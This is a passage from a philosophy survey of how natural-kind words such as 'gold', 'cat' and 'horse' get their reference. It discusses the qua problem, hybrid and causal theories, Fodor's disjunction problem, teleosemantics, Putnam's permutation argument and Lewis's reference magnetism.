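| Atomic number 79 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Isotopic mass 197 | Yes | No | No, it affects weight but hardly affects colour |

Using brass as a foil rules out metal as the kind named, just as using a lion ruled out the genus *Panthera*. Pyrites could not have done this, because it isn't a metal. A community that had never used another metal as a foil would therefore have had a weaker claim to have named gold in particular.

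The last row concerns isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons, and so different masses. Gold atoms have 79 protons, and gold's only stable isotope has 118 neutrons, so its mass number is 197. Natural gold consists entirely of this isotope. An ancient goldsmith therefore could not have learned from any nugget whether his word named the element or the isotope, and he had no other isotope of gold to use as a foil.

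Stanford and Kitcher discuss why "gold" nevertheless names the element and not its only stable isotope. According to Schloeder, they treat this as an instance of the qua problem, in which one has to explain how the samples fixed on atomic number, which identifies an element. (Whether earlier use of a word always settles such questions is another matter, on which Schloeder appeals to the isotopes of lead.)

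The first condition in the definition suggests an explanation, because K has to help cause *every* property on the list. Gold's colour and softness depend on its electrons. An atom has as many electrons as protons, and adding or removing a few neutrons makes almost no difference to how the electrons behave. But neutrons supply about three-fifths of a gold atom's mass. The number of protons therefore helps to explain both why gold is yellow and why it is heavy, while the number of neutrons helps to explain only why it is heavy. If the community's list had mentioned only weight, this reason for excluding the isotope would not apply.

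The explanation also depends on what counts as part of a total cause. A nucleus with 79 protons and far fewer neutrons would soon decay, so without its neutrons there would be no yellow nugget. If everything that keeps the atom in existence is part of the total cause of its colour, then the isotope meets both conditions. For the definition to work for gold, its defenders need to count only what makes a difference to the colour, which is a reasonable way to talk about causes.

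Rubies raise a difficulty for the same point. Geçmen observes that sapphire shares every property of ruby except the colour, and that nobody counts a stone of the wrong colour as a ruby. Both are crystals of aluminium oxide, and traces of chromium make ruby red. Suppose the list for "ruby" contains redness and hardness, and a blue sapphire is one of the foils. The crystal structure contributes to both properties, but the sapphire has it too. The sapphire lacks the chromium, but chromium does little to make the ruby hard. Neither meets both conditions, so on a strict reading "ruby" refers to nothing.

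One could avoid this result by treating the crystal and its chromium together as a single constitution. But then 79 protons together with 118 neutrons would seem to count as one too, and "gold" might again name the isotope. Stanford and Kitcher could instead say that "ruby" is a jeweller's word, not a natural-kind word, so their definition doesn't apply to it. This reply seems better, although it requires deciding which words are natural-kind words before applying the definition.

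Geçmen concludes instead that the interests of the community determine whether "gold" names an element, an isotope or anything yellow, shiny and heavy. This is plausible for the choice between the element and the yellow stuff, because a mint and a costume jeweller care about different things. It helps less with the isotope, because nobody in the ancient world had an interest that the element would have served but the isotope would not.

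### Whether error and ignorance come back

The hybrid theory again makes reference depend on a true description, and its critics say that Kripke's objections from ignorance and error therefore apply to it too. For example, if people had introduced "cat" for a certain animal species and the creatures turned out to be demons, the theory would imply that there are no cats, contrary to Kripke's judgement.

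Devitt and Sterelny reply that this concedes very little to the old theory, on which a description had to single out the thing named. The category doesn't have to do that, and only the people who ground a word need it. Everyone else borrows the word and may be wrong even about the category. People long thought whales were fish, but they were still talking about whales.

That reply protects the borrowers, but somebody must have grounded "whale", and the sailors who did so probably also thought whales were fish. If they were thinking "this kind of fish", their description was false and the grounding should have failed. Hybrid theorists can say that the sailors also thought of whales as animals, which was true, and that the grounding depended on this broader category. But "animal" leaves open whether the sailors named one species of whale, all whales or all mammals. Hybrid theorists need a category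 broad enough for ignorant people to get right and narrow enough to select a kind, and it isn't obvious that there always is one.

Richard Miller, a critic of the hybrid theory, points out that medieval Europeans referred to magnets even though they were badly mistaken about what makes a magnet work. This is evidence against a theory that requires namers to describe the underlying nature correctly, but not against Stanford and Kitcher's theory, which requires only that namers be right about properties they can use, such as attracting iron.

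Kripke's story about blue gold is a better test of their definition. In that story, the air around the mines made the blue samples look yellow, so they didn't fit the community's list, but Kripke judges that the word still referred to gold. The simplest repair is to replace "is yellow" on the list with "looks yellow to us". The samples did look yellow, and their atomic constitution, along with the air, would have helped cause that. A list of appearances is therefore less open to error than a list of properties, but a community could still be so badly mistaken that hardly anything on its list was true of its samples.

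Iikawa and Sasaki argue that descriptions lead to trouble however one chooses them. No description that people had in the sixteenth century could distinguish water from Twin Earth's XYZ. If we demand a description that does distinguish them, those people failed to refer to water. If we don't, they say, we can't explain why the word referred to water and not to XYZ. (Their own solution is to let later theorists help to determine what earlier speakers referred to.)

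The hybrid theory has an answer to this dilemma. Speakers on Earth and Twin Earth can both think "this liquid", and their words will refer to different liquids because the speakers are in contact with different liquids. The description needs to distinguish only between kinds to which the same sample belongs, and no sample of pure water is also a sample of XYZ. The argument has more force against theories on which the description alone determines reference.

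Devitt and Sterelny require a description only from the people who ground a word, but Fernández Moreno (2016), in *The Reference of Natural Kind Terms*, holds that borrowing, like grounding, requires both a causal connection and a description. If he is right, far more speakers need a true description, and Kripke's cases of ignorance threaten the hybrid theory as well.

### How "animal" got its reference

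Reinikainen raises a different objection, that the hybrid theory has no starting point. It runs as follows:

1. To ground "tiger", someone needs a true and informative description, such as "animal species".
2. That description helps her only if it already refers to something.
3. If "animal" got its reference from a grounding, whoever grounded it also needed a true and informative description, such as "living thing".
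4. The same is true of "living thing", and of any description that helped to ground it.

The sequence can't end with a word like "thing", which is too uninformative to select anything. It can't lead back to "tiger" either, since that would be circular. So if people can refer to anything, some words or thoughts must get their reference without a further description.

The hybrid theorists accept this. Devitt and Sterelny had rejected the pure description theory on similar grounds, because it explains the reference of one word through other words without explaining how any of them connects with the world. They regard the hybrid theory as an account of how words like "tiger" depend on more basic representations, and say that the qua problem gives ample reason to look elsewhere for an account of how reference is *ultimately* fixed.

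Sterelny looked to teleology, the study of what things are for. On a teleological theory of content, a simple mental state represents whatever evolution or learning has given it the function of responding to, much as the heart has the function of pumping blood. Perhaps people can respond to animals in this way, without describing them, and use this capacity when they name tigers. Jutronić thinks the most promising theory of this type is one that the philosopher Karen Neander published in 2017. But Sterelny warned that any attempt to extend such theories to human beliefs and desires faces "the most appalling difficulties".

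This stops the regress, provided that some teleological theory works. The objection shows only that not every word or thought can refer in the hybrid way, which Devitt and Sterelny never claimed. But if a thought can refer to animals in general without a description, it is unclear why "tiger" can't refer to tigers in the same way. If it can, the description is unnecessary in the cases for which Devitt and Sterelny introduced it. They would need to show that the simple mechanism works for a few broad categories but not for the thousands of kinds that people have named. Several philosophers have argued instead that causation can select the kind without any description.

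### "Dog" before "animal"

Reinikainen supports the objection with evidence about children from the psychologist Paul Bloom. Children learn "dog" before "animal" and "car" before "vehicle". This doesn't seem to be just because adults talk more about dogs than about animals in general. Children also find it more natural to classify an unfamiliar object at the level of dogs or cars than at a broader level. If the first language users were like children in this respect, they named dogs or tigers before they could describe anything as an animal. Reinikainen says this argument is less secure than the others, since nobody knows how language began.

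On Devitt and Sterelny's view, most children who learn "dog" are borrowing the word, and borrowers don't need to categorize what it refers to. So the order in which children learn words is compatible with the hybrid theory, and the argument depends entirely on the comparison with the first speakers. Someone who lacks the *word* "animal" may still be able to think of a thing as an animal. Devitt and Sterelny require only that the namer do this "at some level", which they allow may be unconscious.

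The evidence also raises another problem for hybrid theorists. If people naturally take a new word to stand for dogs rather than animals or spaniels, this tendency already selects a level of classification. Hybrid theorists can say that having the tendency means unconsciously thinking of the sample as a member of a particular category. But a child could have it without representing any category, just by responding in the same way to one dog after another. In that case, the tendency would not be a description that could be true or false of the dog.

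## Whether causation alone can select the kind

If a child can respond in the same way to one dog after another without thinking of dogs as animals, perhaps a person naming a kind can also respond to its members without thinking of what sort of thing they are. The pure causal theory holds that causal relations alone ground some kind words in this way, and that the namer needs no true description of the thing she names. Its defenders accept that people have introduced other words by description, so they need only show that causation is sometimes enough.

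### Causes that act through some of their features

If hot acid breaks a glass beaker, it does so because it is hot, not because it is acidic, whether or not anyone has described it as hot. Richard Miller used this example in 1992 to argue that the qua problem has a purely causal solution. He thought that an animal also acts on us through some of its features and not others, so we can find out which kind a speaker has named from the animal's causal powers alone.

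Miller improved on Sterelny's early proposal, which required the namer to be able to recognize members of the kind. Someone who can pick out kangaroos can also pick out hopping marsupials and tourist attractions, so the ability alone doesn't settle which of these she has named. Miller therefore added a condition on how she acquired the ability. As Jutronić reports his rule, a speaker can ground a word on a kind Q through contact with a thing if the thing, *qua* Q, causes her to acquire a reliable ability to discriminate Qs.

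To decide whether an animal had this effect as a kangaroo or as a marsupial, Miller asks what it would have caused if it had been a marsupial but not a kangaroo, and what it would have caused if it had been a kangaroo but not a marsupial. However, kangaroos are presumably marsupials by nature. If so, the animal could not have been a kangaroo without being a marsupial, and it is hard to see what could make one answer to the second question better than another.

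He does better when he describes what the speaker has learned. She now thinks "kangaroo" when she meets kangaroos but not when she meets koalas, and this rules out marsupials in general as the kind she named. Jutronić objects that people can name a kind without being able to recognize its members reliably. This objection seems right. Someone who has seen only very hairy cats might refuse to call a hairless one a cat, but her word "cat" would still apply to it.

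Jutronić also argues that the speaker must still think about which of the animal's causal powers is at work. Miller would deny this, since he holds that people are often unaware of what produced their ability. He regards it as a brute fact that children who know fewer than a hundred words learn to respond in one way to dogs and in another to cats. But he needs to explain this fact, not just point it out, because the qua problem is to say what makes the child's response a response to *dogs*.

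### Adam's elephant

In 2023, Max Deutsch dropped the requirement that the namer be able to recognize anything. In his example, Adam sees a large, strange creature in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". Deutsch holds that the creature caused Adam to say this by being an elephant, not by being loud, and that this is why the word refers to elephants. He thinks there was never a special problem about reference to solve, just as we don't ask for a further explanation of why the acid broke the beaker by its heat.

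Deutsch offers no account of how to tell which features of a cause are relevant to its effect. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, takes a test from the writers he relies on. Suppose that an event c, which has the feature F, causes an event e, which has the feature G. In symbols, where "¬" means "not" and "A □→ B" means "if A had been the case, B would have been the case":

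- F is causally relevant if ¬F(c) □→ ¬G(e).
- F is causally irrelevant if ¬F(c) □→ G(e).

If the liquid had been cold, the glass would not have broken, so the heat was relevant. If the liquid had not been acidic, the glass would still have broken, so the acidity was irrelevant. (The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough alone, as when two snipers shoot the same target, but there is no reason to think namings are usually like this.) Deutsch needs the corresponding claims about Adam to be true. If the creature had not been an elephant, Adam would not have said what he said, but if it had been a quiet elephant, he would still have said it.

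Even if both claims are true, they don't show that being an elephant was the *only* relevant feature. The shape of the beaker and the thickness of its glass made a difference too. This does no harm in the case of the beaker, because nobody needs its breaking to have a single cause. But a word that is to refer to one kind needs a single winner, and Papic finds several other features that pass the test:

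- If Adam had not perceived the creature, he would not have named it.
- If it had been microscopic, he would not have named it.
- If it had been on the other side of the world, he would not have named it.
- If he had not intended to name something, he would not have named it.

Philosophers generally accept that the distinction between causes and background conditions depends on the interests of whoever is explaining the event. People say that a candle caused a house fire, for example, and don't mention the oxygen. Papic concludes that this distinction can't provide an objective basis for reference, even if we call the elephant the cause and the rest background conditions.

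A defender of Deutsch could restrict the candidates to kinds that the creature belongs to. This would exclude Adam's perception, his intention, and being in front of Adam, since none of these is a kind of animal. Papic objects that the restriction assumes we already know which thing is the sample. This objection is fair against anyone trying to solve every form of the qua problem at once, but someone trying to solve only the problem about kinds can take the sample for granted.

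The restriction still allows *mammal*, the sort of candidate that gave rise to the problem. If the creature had not been a mammal, it would not have been an elephant. If Deutsch is right that Adam would have kept quiet had he met anything but an elephant, then he would presumably have kept quiet had he met a crocodile, so being a mammal also passes the test.

It is doubtful that the animal's being an elephant caused Adam to call it an "elephant". He had never seen an elephant before, and he might well have given a rhinoceros the same name. Papic supposes that Adam had already decided to call the next animal he saw an "elephant", in which case he would have called a mouse by that name too.

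Whether a feature makes a difference therefore depends partly on Adam. Segal makes a more general point in *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*, using an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor called every particle in the universe an "H-particle" whenever his dime lay heads up, and thought it obvious that turning the dime over could not change what particles can cause. But someone could build a machine that detects a particle, checks the dime and classifies the particle accordingly. Whether a particle is an H-particle would then affect what the machine does. Almost any feature can be causally relevant if something is built to detect it. So if Adam's naming was sensitive to elephants in particular, we need to know what in Adam made it so.

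Papic suggests that the namer's intention is the obvious candidate. If we have to admit that this intention helped cause the naming, we might as well let its content select the kind, as the hybrid theory does. She repeats the argument in her doctoral dissertation, *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, where she grants that nothing in the basic structure of causal theories prevents a future solution, though she can't see what it would be.

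### Why a description may not settle the matter

In a 2006 book, Martin Kusch gave a reason to doubt that the hybrid theory is any safer. He was writing about a puzzle that Kripke drew from Wittgenstein in 1982. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Your past calculations fit both operations, and Kripke could find no fact about you that shows you meant addition.

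In *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, Douglas (2018) explains how Kusch applied meaning scepticism to naming. Suppose the sceptic says the name "Kripke" refers to Kripke until 2006 and to Putnam afterwards. If the namer had no description in mind, we face the qua problem. If she thought "this individual", the sceptic can ask why "individual" didn't mean "quindividual", a word for things made up of one person's earlier life and another person's later life.

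Douglas replies that a speaker's community accepts some uses of a word and rejects others, and that these habits grow out of the word's causal history. Other speakers would not let anyone use "individual" for a mixture of Kripke and Putnam, so their practice already limits what the namer's description can apply to. This reply may work for people who name things in an established language, but it doesn't work for the first people who ever named anything, because they had no practice to rely on. Their case was the one that made the regress of descriptions a problem for the hybrid theory.

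### The feature that explains the others

Reinikainen defends the pure theory by arguing that a kind word refers to the property that explains most of what the namer perceives, whether or not she has any idea what that property is. In the example of "cat", the namer sees that an animal has whiskers, hunts and is cute, and these features lead her to point at it and say "I name that kind of thing 'cat'". Its being a cat explains why it has these features, but having whiskers doesn't explain why it is a cat, since a tiger cub has whiskers too.

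Reinikainen takes the notion of a super-explanatory property from a 2020 paper by Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau. Such a property explains a great many of a kind's other properties and why they occur together. The molecular structure of water explains its boiling point, its freezing point and why so many things dissolve in it. For animals, Godman and her colleagues point to the shared ancestry of a species' members. Reinikainen adds the animal's genes and the conditions in which it grew up.

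This proposal deals with all of Papic's cases. The elephant's location explains hardly anything about how it looks and sounds, and Adam's intention explains nothing about the elephant. The proposal also fits Kripke's judgement about demons. If the creatures we call cats turned out to be demons, something would still explain their whiskers and habits, and "cat" would refer to things of that kind. But nothing comparable explained what the women accused of witchcraft had in common, so "witch" referred to no one.

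A reviewer of Reinikainen's paper objected that being a mammal explains some of the cat's features too. Reinikainen's answer compares sets. Let A be all the features of the cat that the namer can perceive. Let C be the ones that its being a cat explains, F the ones explained by its belonging to the cat family, and M the ones explained by its being a mammal. Then:

*M ⊂ F ⊂ C ⊆ A*

Being a mammal explains why the animal has fur, but not why it has retractable claws or is so much smaller than a lion. Only being a cat explains the vast majority of the animal's features, so the word refers to cats.

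This answer works against broader kinds, but it creates a difficulty about narrower ones. Suppose that the animal is a Siamese, with a pale coat, dark ears and blue eyes. Being a Siamese explains everything that being a cat explains, plus these features. If the word refers to the kind that explains the *most*, it refers only to Siamese cats. If a kind only has to explain the vast majority of the features, then *cat* and *Siamese* both qualify, and the test again fails to select a single kind. Reinikainen thinks that for many kinds, including cats, only one property is super-explanatory, and leaves cases with several for further work. But a breed has its own ancestry and characteristic genes, so it isn't clear why being a Siamese shouldn't count as super-explanatory too.

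The best repair is to use more samples, as with the Siberian tiger. If the namer also applies the word to a tabby, being a Siamese can't explain the features that the two animals share. But a single encounter may then leave the word's reference unsettled until people have applied it to a more varied set of animals. A causal theorist can accept this, since Devitt already allowed that people ground the same word many times.

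The reviewer also objected that the proposal makes it impossible to name any group above the species by causal contact alone. Reinikainen replies that a speaker could see several different species and call each of them an "animal". For this to work, we again have to count only the features the samples share, because being an animal explains very little of what someone sees when she looks at a cat, a snake and a trout, but a good deal of what they have in common, such as moving about and eating.

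That seems a possible history for the word "animal", provided the speaker groups the samples simply in response to such features. If she groups them because she already thinks of them as animals, she is relying on a description again. The proposal also implies that nobody could name the whole order of monotremes by pointing at a single echidna without using a description. Reinikainen can accept that, because the pure theory is only about some words. Reinikainen also admits that the proposal doesn't explain why the word refers to whole cats, since a brief stage in a cat's life would have the same effects on the namer as the cat itself.

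One may also ask why a word should refer to the property that explains the samples' features rather than to the features themselves, which are closer causes of the naming. An answer can be drawn from Millikan's *Thoughts of Real Kinds*. No gene or visible feature is common to all dogs, she says, but dogs are alike because they descend from the same ancestors, so what a veterinary student learns from one dog will probably be true of the next. There is no such reason for red triangular things to be alike in other ways, so we can't infer the taste of one from the taste of another. A word for dogs is therefore much more useful than a word for red triangles. This explains why words tend to refer to explanatory kinds, but not why "dog" refers to dogs rather than to mammals, which are also alike because of common descent.

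### A cow on a dark night

Miller's theory relied on what the speaker is disposed to respond to, and people sometimes respond to the wrong things. Penelope Maddy had already met this difficulty in 1984, when she suggested that groups of nerve cells determine which kind a speaker is naming. According to Papic, Maddy's idea was that contact with gold stimulates a different group of cells from contact with yellow things or with metals. But a distant cow can stimulate the cells that usually respond to horses, and a horse in complete darkness stimulates nothing. If "horse" were true of whatever stimulates those cells, it would be true of some cows and false of some horses. (Maddy tried to avoid this result by holding that some kinds are objectively more natural than others.)

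Philosophers of mind call this the disjunction problem. Fodor, who held that people think using symbols in the brain, raised it in 1984. Horses cause the symbol for horses, HORSE, but so does a cow on a dark night. If a symbol meant whatever causes it, HORSE would mean *horse or cow on a dark night*. A person who saw the cow and thought HORSE would then be thinking something true, and mistakes would be impossible.

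Deutsch regards the disjunction problem as a variety of the qua problem. In both, causation leaves too many equally good candidates for what a symbol stands for. Once speakers have grounded the public word "horse" in horses, anyone who later applies it to a cow is mistaken. But people don't ground the symbols in their brains through a baptism, so a causal theory of thought has to distinguish the right causes from the wrong ones in some other way.

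Fodor's solution, which needs no baptism or description, was to look at how the causal connections depend on one another. Cows cause the symbol HORSE only because horses do. If horses didn't have this effect, a cow that looked like a horse wouldn't have it either, but horses would still cause HORSE even if we never mistook a cow for one. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and held that a symbol means the thing whose connection to it doesn't depend on the others in this way.

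The main objection is that it's unclear what makes the dependence run in this direction. The natural explanation of why cows cause HORSE is that HORSE means horse and some cows look like horses, but this uses the meaning to explain the dependence, when Fodor needed the dependence to explain the meaning. Horses also cause HORSE partly through their appearance, and that appearance might still have caused it if horses had looked different. The appearance therefore seems to be the more basic cause, so perhaps HORSE means only *horse-like appearance*. Fodor replied, correctly, that no single appearance is needed, because a whinny or a hoofprint can also make someone think of a horse. But the obvious explanation is that people take whinnies and hoofprints as signs of horses, which again presupposes that they can think about horses.

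Robert Rupert proposed a simpler measure in 1999, for symbols that stand for natural kinds. On his best-test theory, such a symbol refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. Roughly, for each kind we take the occasions on which a member of the kind has caused the person to think anything, and ask on what proportion of them it caused this symbol. The following figures are invented:

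| Kind | Encounters that caused some thought | Encounters that caused HORSE | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Cows | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Mammals | 10,000 | 98 | About 1% |
| Przewalski's horses | 5 | 5 | 100% |

The theory easily excludes cows, and it excludes mammals because most of the mammals a person meets don't make her think of horses. It has trouble with the last row, Przewalski's horse, a wild horse from central Asia that many zoologists classify as a subspecies. If someone has seen five of them, all in good light at a zoo, then all five made her think of horses. That is a higher rate than for horses in general, so HORSE should refer only to Przewalski's horses. Rupert could deny that a subspecies is a natural kind, but then he would have to decide which groups count as natural kinds before the measure could select one. Reinikainen's proposal had the same problem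 with the Siamese cat.

Like the teleological theories that attracted Sterelny, Millikan's theory appeals to function. Animals still have hearts because hearts pumped blood in the past, so a heart that fails to pump blood is still supposed to pump it. She thinks representations are similar. A frog has nerve cells that fire when something small and dark moves past, and its tongue then shoots out. Snapping in response to this signal helped the frog's ancestors survive only when there was food in front of them. On her theory, the signal therefore means that food is there, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake, even if pellets set off the signal most of the time. If the signal instead meant whatever most often caused it, snapping at pellets would not be a mistake in that case.

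People don't inherit a symbol for horses, so Millikan has to extend the account to what they learn. *Thoughts of Real Kinds* cites evidence that children learn dozens of words for concrete things, such as "milk" and "juice", well before they learn words for colours, shapes and sizes. She takes this to suggest that people can think of a kind without first being able to think of its properties. If so, a thought could get its function from helping a child keep track of dogs and learn about them, even if the child had no description of dogs to begin with.

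Fodor objected that functions are no more specific than causes. The things the frog's ancestors caught were flies, but they were also food and small dark moving objects. As long as these went together, snapping at one was snapping at the others, and natural selection could not have favoured frogs for catching food *rather than* flies. Defenders of teleological theories disagree about what the frog represents. Millikan says it represents what it needs, while Neander says it represents the visible features that its nerve cells detect. On Neander's view, a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't misrepresented anything. Papic concludes that teleological theories leave content as undetermined as the causal theories of reference do.

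People do more with their thoughts than frogs do, which narrows down the kinds those thoughts could be about. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse will find out when she tries to ride it, and a breeder who treated all mammals alike would fail to breed horses. But this helps only where someone's dealings with the candidate kinds have distinguished between them. The ancient goldsmith's dealings with gold never distinguished the element from its only stable isotope, so they could not have given his thought the function of tracking one rather than the other.

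## Putnam's permutation argument and the appeal to natural properties

The ancient goldsmith's nuggets belonged to both of the kinds he might have named. In the late 1970s Putnam began to argue that the possible referents of a word are much less restricted than that example suggests. He claimed that, on assumptions many causal theorists share, nothing rules out that "cat" refers to dogs or to cherries.

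Putnam helped found the causal theory, but the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* dates his apparent change of mind to 1976. He was attacking what he called metaphysical realism, a term he now used for more than a view about natural kinds. Metaphysical realists, in his sense, hold that our words stand for parts of a world that is independent of how we represent it, and that even a theory that passed every possible test might be false. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) argued that they can't explain how words come to stand for those parts.

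### A permutation of three things

Suppose the world contains only a cat called Nana, a dog called Fido and a parrot called Polly, and that the only chasing in it is Fido's chasing of Nana. Now let Fido take Nana's place, Polly take Fido's and Nana take Polly's. A reshuffling in which each place gets exactly one new occupant is a permutation. Nothing in the world actually moves. We use the permutation only to give the words new things to stand for:

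| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | Nana | Fido |
| "Fido" | Fido | Polly |
| "Polly" | Polly | Nana |
| "is a cat" | True of Nana | True of Fido |
| "chases" | Relates Fido to Nana | Relates Polly to Fido |

"Nana is a cat" is still true, because "Nana" now stands for Fido and "is a cat" is now true of Fido. "Fido chases Nana" is now about Polly and Fido, and it is still true because "chases" now stands for a different relation, which Polly bears to Fido. One thing bears this relation to another if the thing the first replaced chases the thing the second replaced. False sentences also stay false. For example, "Polly is a cat" is now about Nana, and the reinterpreted "is a cat" isn't true of her.

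The same holds for any number of things. Write π(a) for whatever takes the place of a, P for the extension of a predicate, and P′ for its new extension, which consists of whatever takes the places of the things in P. Then:

π(a) is in P′ if and only if a is in P.

So every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Every longer sentence does too, because "not" and "and" form sentences whose truth depends only on the truth of the shorter ones, and "everything" still covers the same three things. Yet every name and predicate now stands for something different. If the truth of our sentences were all that fixed reference, "cat" could stand for almost anything.

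One might hope to exclude the new interpretation by considering what would be true in other possible situations. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam showed that this doesn't help either. He reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" as follows:

- If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" stands for cherries and "mat" for trees.
- If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, "cat" stands for cats and "mat" for mats.
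- In every other situation, "cat" stands for cherries and "mat" for quarks.

Under Putnam's reinterpretation, "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same possible situations as before. In our world some cats are on mats and some cherries are on trees, so the reinterpreted "cat" stands for cherries.

Someone who says that reference is radically indeterminate may seem to refute herself, since she needs her own word "cherries" to stand for cherries. *Does the indeterminacy of reference rest on a mistake?* defends the thesis against that charge. But PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam thought the thesis absurd and meant its absurdity to count against metaphysical realism.

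### Whether causation is just more theory

People's use of the name "Nana" goes back to Nana and not to Fido, which seems to exclude the permuted interpretation. Putnam replied that adding a causal theory of reference to our other beliefs is "just adding more theory". Suppose the small world also contains a written token of the name "Nana", which the permutation maps to itself. Nana caused this token, and it refers to her. On the permuted interpretation, "caused" stands for a relation that Fido bears to the token, and "refers to" stands for a relation that the token bears to Fido, so the sentence "this token refers to what caused it" is still true. The sentence could exclude the permuted interpretation only if "caused" already stood for causation, and Putnam thought that only "metaphysical glue" would attach the word to that relation.

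Devitt objected to this in 1983, and the philosopher David Lewis agreed with him in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). A causal theorist claims that causation fixes reference, not that our *sentence* about causation does. The permuted interpretation makes the sentence true, but it assigns Fido to a token that Nana caused, so causation itself excludes it. Similarly, reinterpreting "vitamin C prevents scurvy" by a permutation would not change which sailors got scurvy.

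Putnam understood this reply and accused those who gave it of begging the question. Lewis explains how the deadlock arises. Whatever a causal theorist says, a challenger can ask how the theorist's words got their reference. If she repeats her account, she seems to assume what she was supposed to prove. But her account may still be correct, and her words may refer because of the very relation she describes.

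Ernest Sosa called the exchange an impasse. Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, denies this, arguing that Putnam only repeated his charge. The debate does seem to be a standoff, because neither side can persuade the other without using words whose reference is in dispute. But Putnam was trying to show that causation can't fix reference, which requires the premise that a relation can constrain reference only if we adopt a theory about it. He came close to stating this premise when he wrote, "We interpret our languages or nothing does". Externalists have always denied this premise, since they hold that a speaker's words may refer because of events she knows nothing about.

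Putnam also allowed that philosophers who believe in a mysterious mental power of grasping things could escape the argument, though he thought them unscientific. This exception is hard to justify. Lewis asks why "grasps" should be any harder to reinterpret than "causes". If a real power of grasping could fix reference without the help of a theory, it is unclear why real causation couldn't.

Putnam's own solution was to explain understanding through procedures for verifying sentences instead of relations between words and things. He thought that once we understand a language in this way, it is trivial that "cat" refers to cats, because we don't intend the word to refer to dogs. He later redirected the argument against indirect realism, the view that we perceive outside objects only through something in our minds. Reynolds argues in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal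 theory of reference* that this target makes better sense of Putnam's replies to the causal theory.

By 1997 Devitt no longer thought his reply was enough. A word stands in causal relations to many things, and someone could use a different one of these relations to define a rival to reference that connects "cat" with dogs. Devitt answered that reference matters, and its rival doesn't, because reference helps explain what people do. When someone thinks "I love that cat" and strokes a cat, Nana, part of the explanation is that her thought refers to cats. The rival relation between her thought and dogs explains nothing about what she did.

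Putnam had replied to such causal accounts that a cat's being on a mat is the same event under his strange interpretation as under the ordinary one, so no word could be causally connected with the event under one interpretation and not the other. Devitt finds this hard to accept, and says that even if it were right, it wouldn't follow that cats have the same causes and effects as cherries.

Devitt's appeal to action distinguishes dogs from cherries well, but anyone who strokes Nana also strokes a mammal, so the action doesn't settle which kind a word refers to. He admits that this difficulty, the qua problem, remains, and doubts that historical chains alone can solve it.

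### Natural properties as better candidates

Lewis accepted Devitt's reply but did not rely on causation. He preferred causal descriptivism, on which the speaker's description itself mentions the causal chain, and he admitted that this is just more theory. So he looked for his constraint in the things our words stand for. Most of the countless classes of things in the world are miscellaneous. Adapting an idea of G. H. Merrill's, Lewis proposed that a class is a better candidate for reference the more natural it is, meaning the more its boundaries follow real similarities and differences. Philosophers call this reference magnetism.

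Lewis treats naturalness as a matter of degree. The class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, which is more natural than the class of green things. The class of grue things is less natural still. (Roughly, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.) The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to the fundamental ones. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making our overall theory true and giving our words natural things to stand for. This allows "grue" to stand for grue things, because people introduced the word for that purpose.

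Suppose that there are as many cats as dogs and that a permutation exchanges them. "Cat" would then refer to dogs, which are as natural a class as cats. But "weighs four kilograms" would have to be true of every dog that had replaced a four-kilogram cat, and those dogs might weigh anything. Almost every other predicate would also refer to a less natural class. On this proposal, the usual interpretation is correct because its referents are more natural *overall*.

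Putnam could reply that "natural" is also open to reinterpretation. Lewis answers, as he and Devitt did about causation, that the referents have to be natural, and it isn't enough for our sentences about naturalness to come out true. The proposal assumes that some classifications are objectively better than others. Van Fraassen's *Putnam's Paradox* (1997) calls this position anti-nominalism. Putnam called it "spooky", but Lewis thought it was part of taking physics seriously, since physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental.

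A more pressing worry is that naturalness might select the wrong interpretation. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, points out that we can also interpret a consistent theory as a theory about numbers, and that the referents need not be especially unnatural. Logicians can define suitable predicates in arithmetic for any consistent theory whose axioms a computer could list. Such a definition might be shorter than a definition of cats in terms of mass and charge. If so, "cat" would refer to certain numbers.

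Schwarz doubts that Lewis believed the proposal himself. In most of his work, Lewis held that conventions fix the conditions under which people may utter whole sentences, such as "it's raining", and that any assignment of values to single words will do if it yields those conditions. He used naturalness mainly to interpret people's thoughts. When someone orders mushroom soup, her behaviour may also fit a desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. She presumably doesn't want that, and Lewis held that the more natural interpretation of her mind is the right one. Schwarz thinks that ordinary assumptions about what people want would rule out the kangaroo interpretation anyway. He also asks why, among assignments that fit the sentences equally well, we should call the most natural one correct and not the second most natural.

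Williams (2005) gives part of an answer by arguing that the proposal follows from ideas that have independent support, so it isn't an arbitrary addition. One of these ideas is that when two theories fit the data equally well, the one in more natural terms is better. An account of what people's words mean is itself a theory, so we should judge it by the same standard. Williams nevertheless finds that the proposal has severe limitations.

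Schloeder calls reference magnetism a strained notion and cites Jared Warren, who argued against it in 2023. Warren grants for the sake of argument that some properties are more natural than others, but objects that their supposed pull on our words is arbitrarily weak. He thinks the best explanation is that there is no pull. A defender might reply that naturalness matters only when everything else fails to decide between interpretations, but she then has to show that it settles what a word refers to in those cases, not just which interpretation we find convenient. David Chalmers finds the idea of reference magnets interesting, but sees little reason to believe that worldly factors largely independent of how we think fix what we refer to.

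### Gold, metal and the isotope

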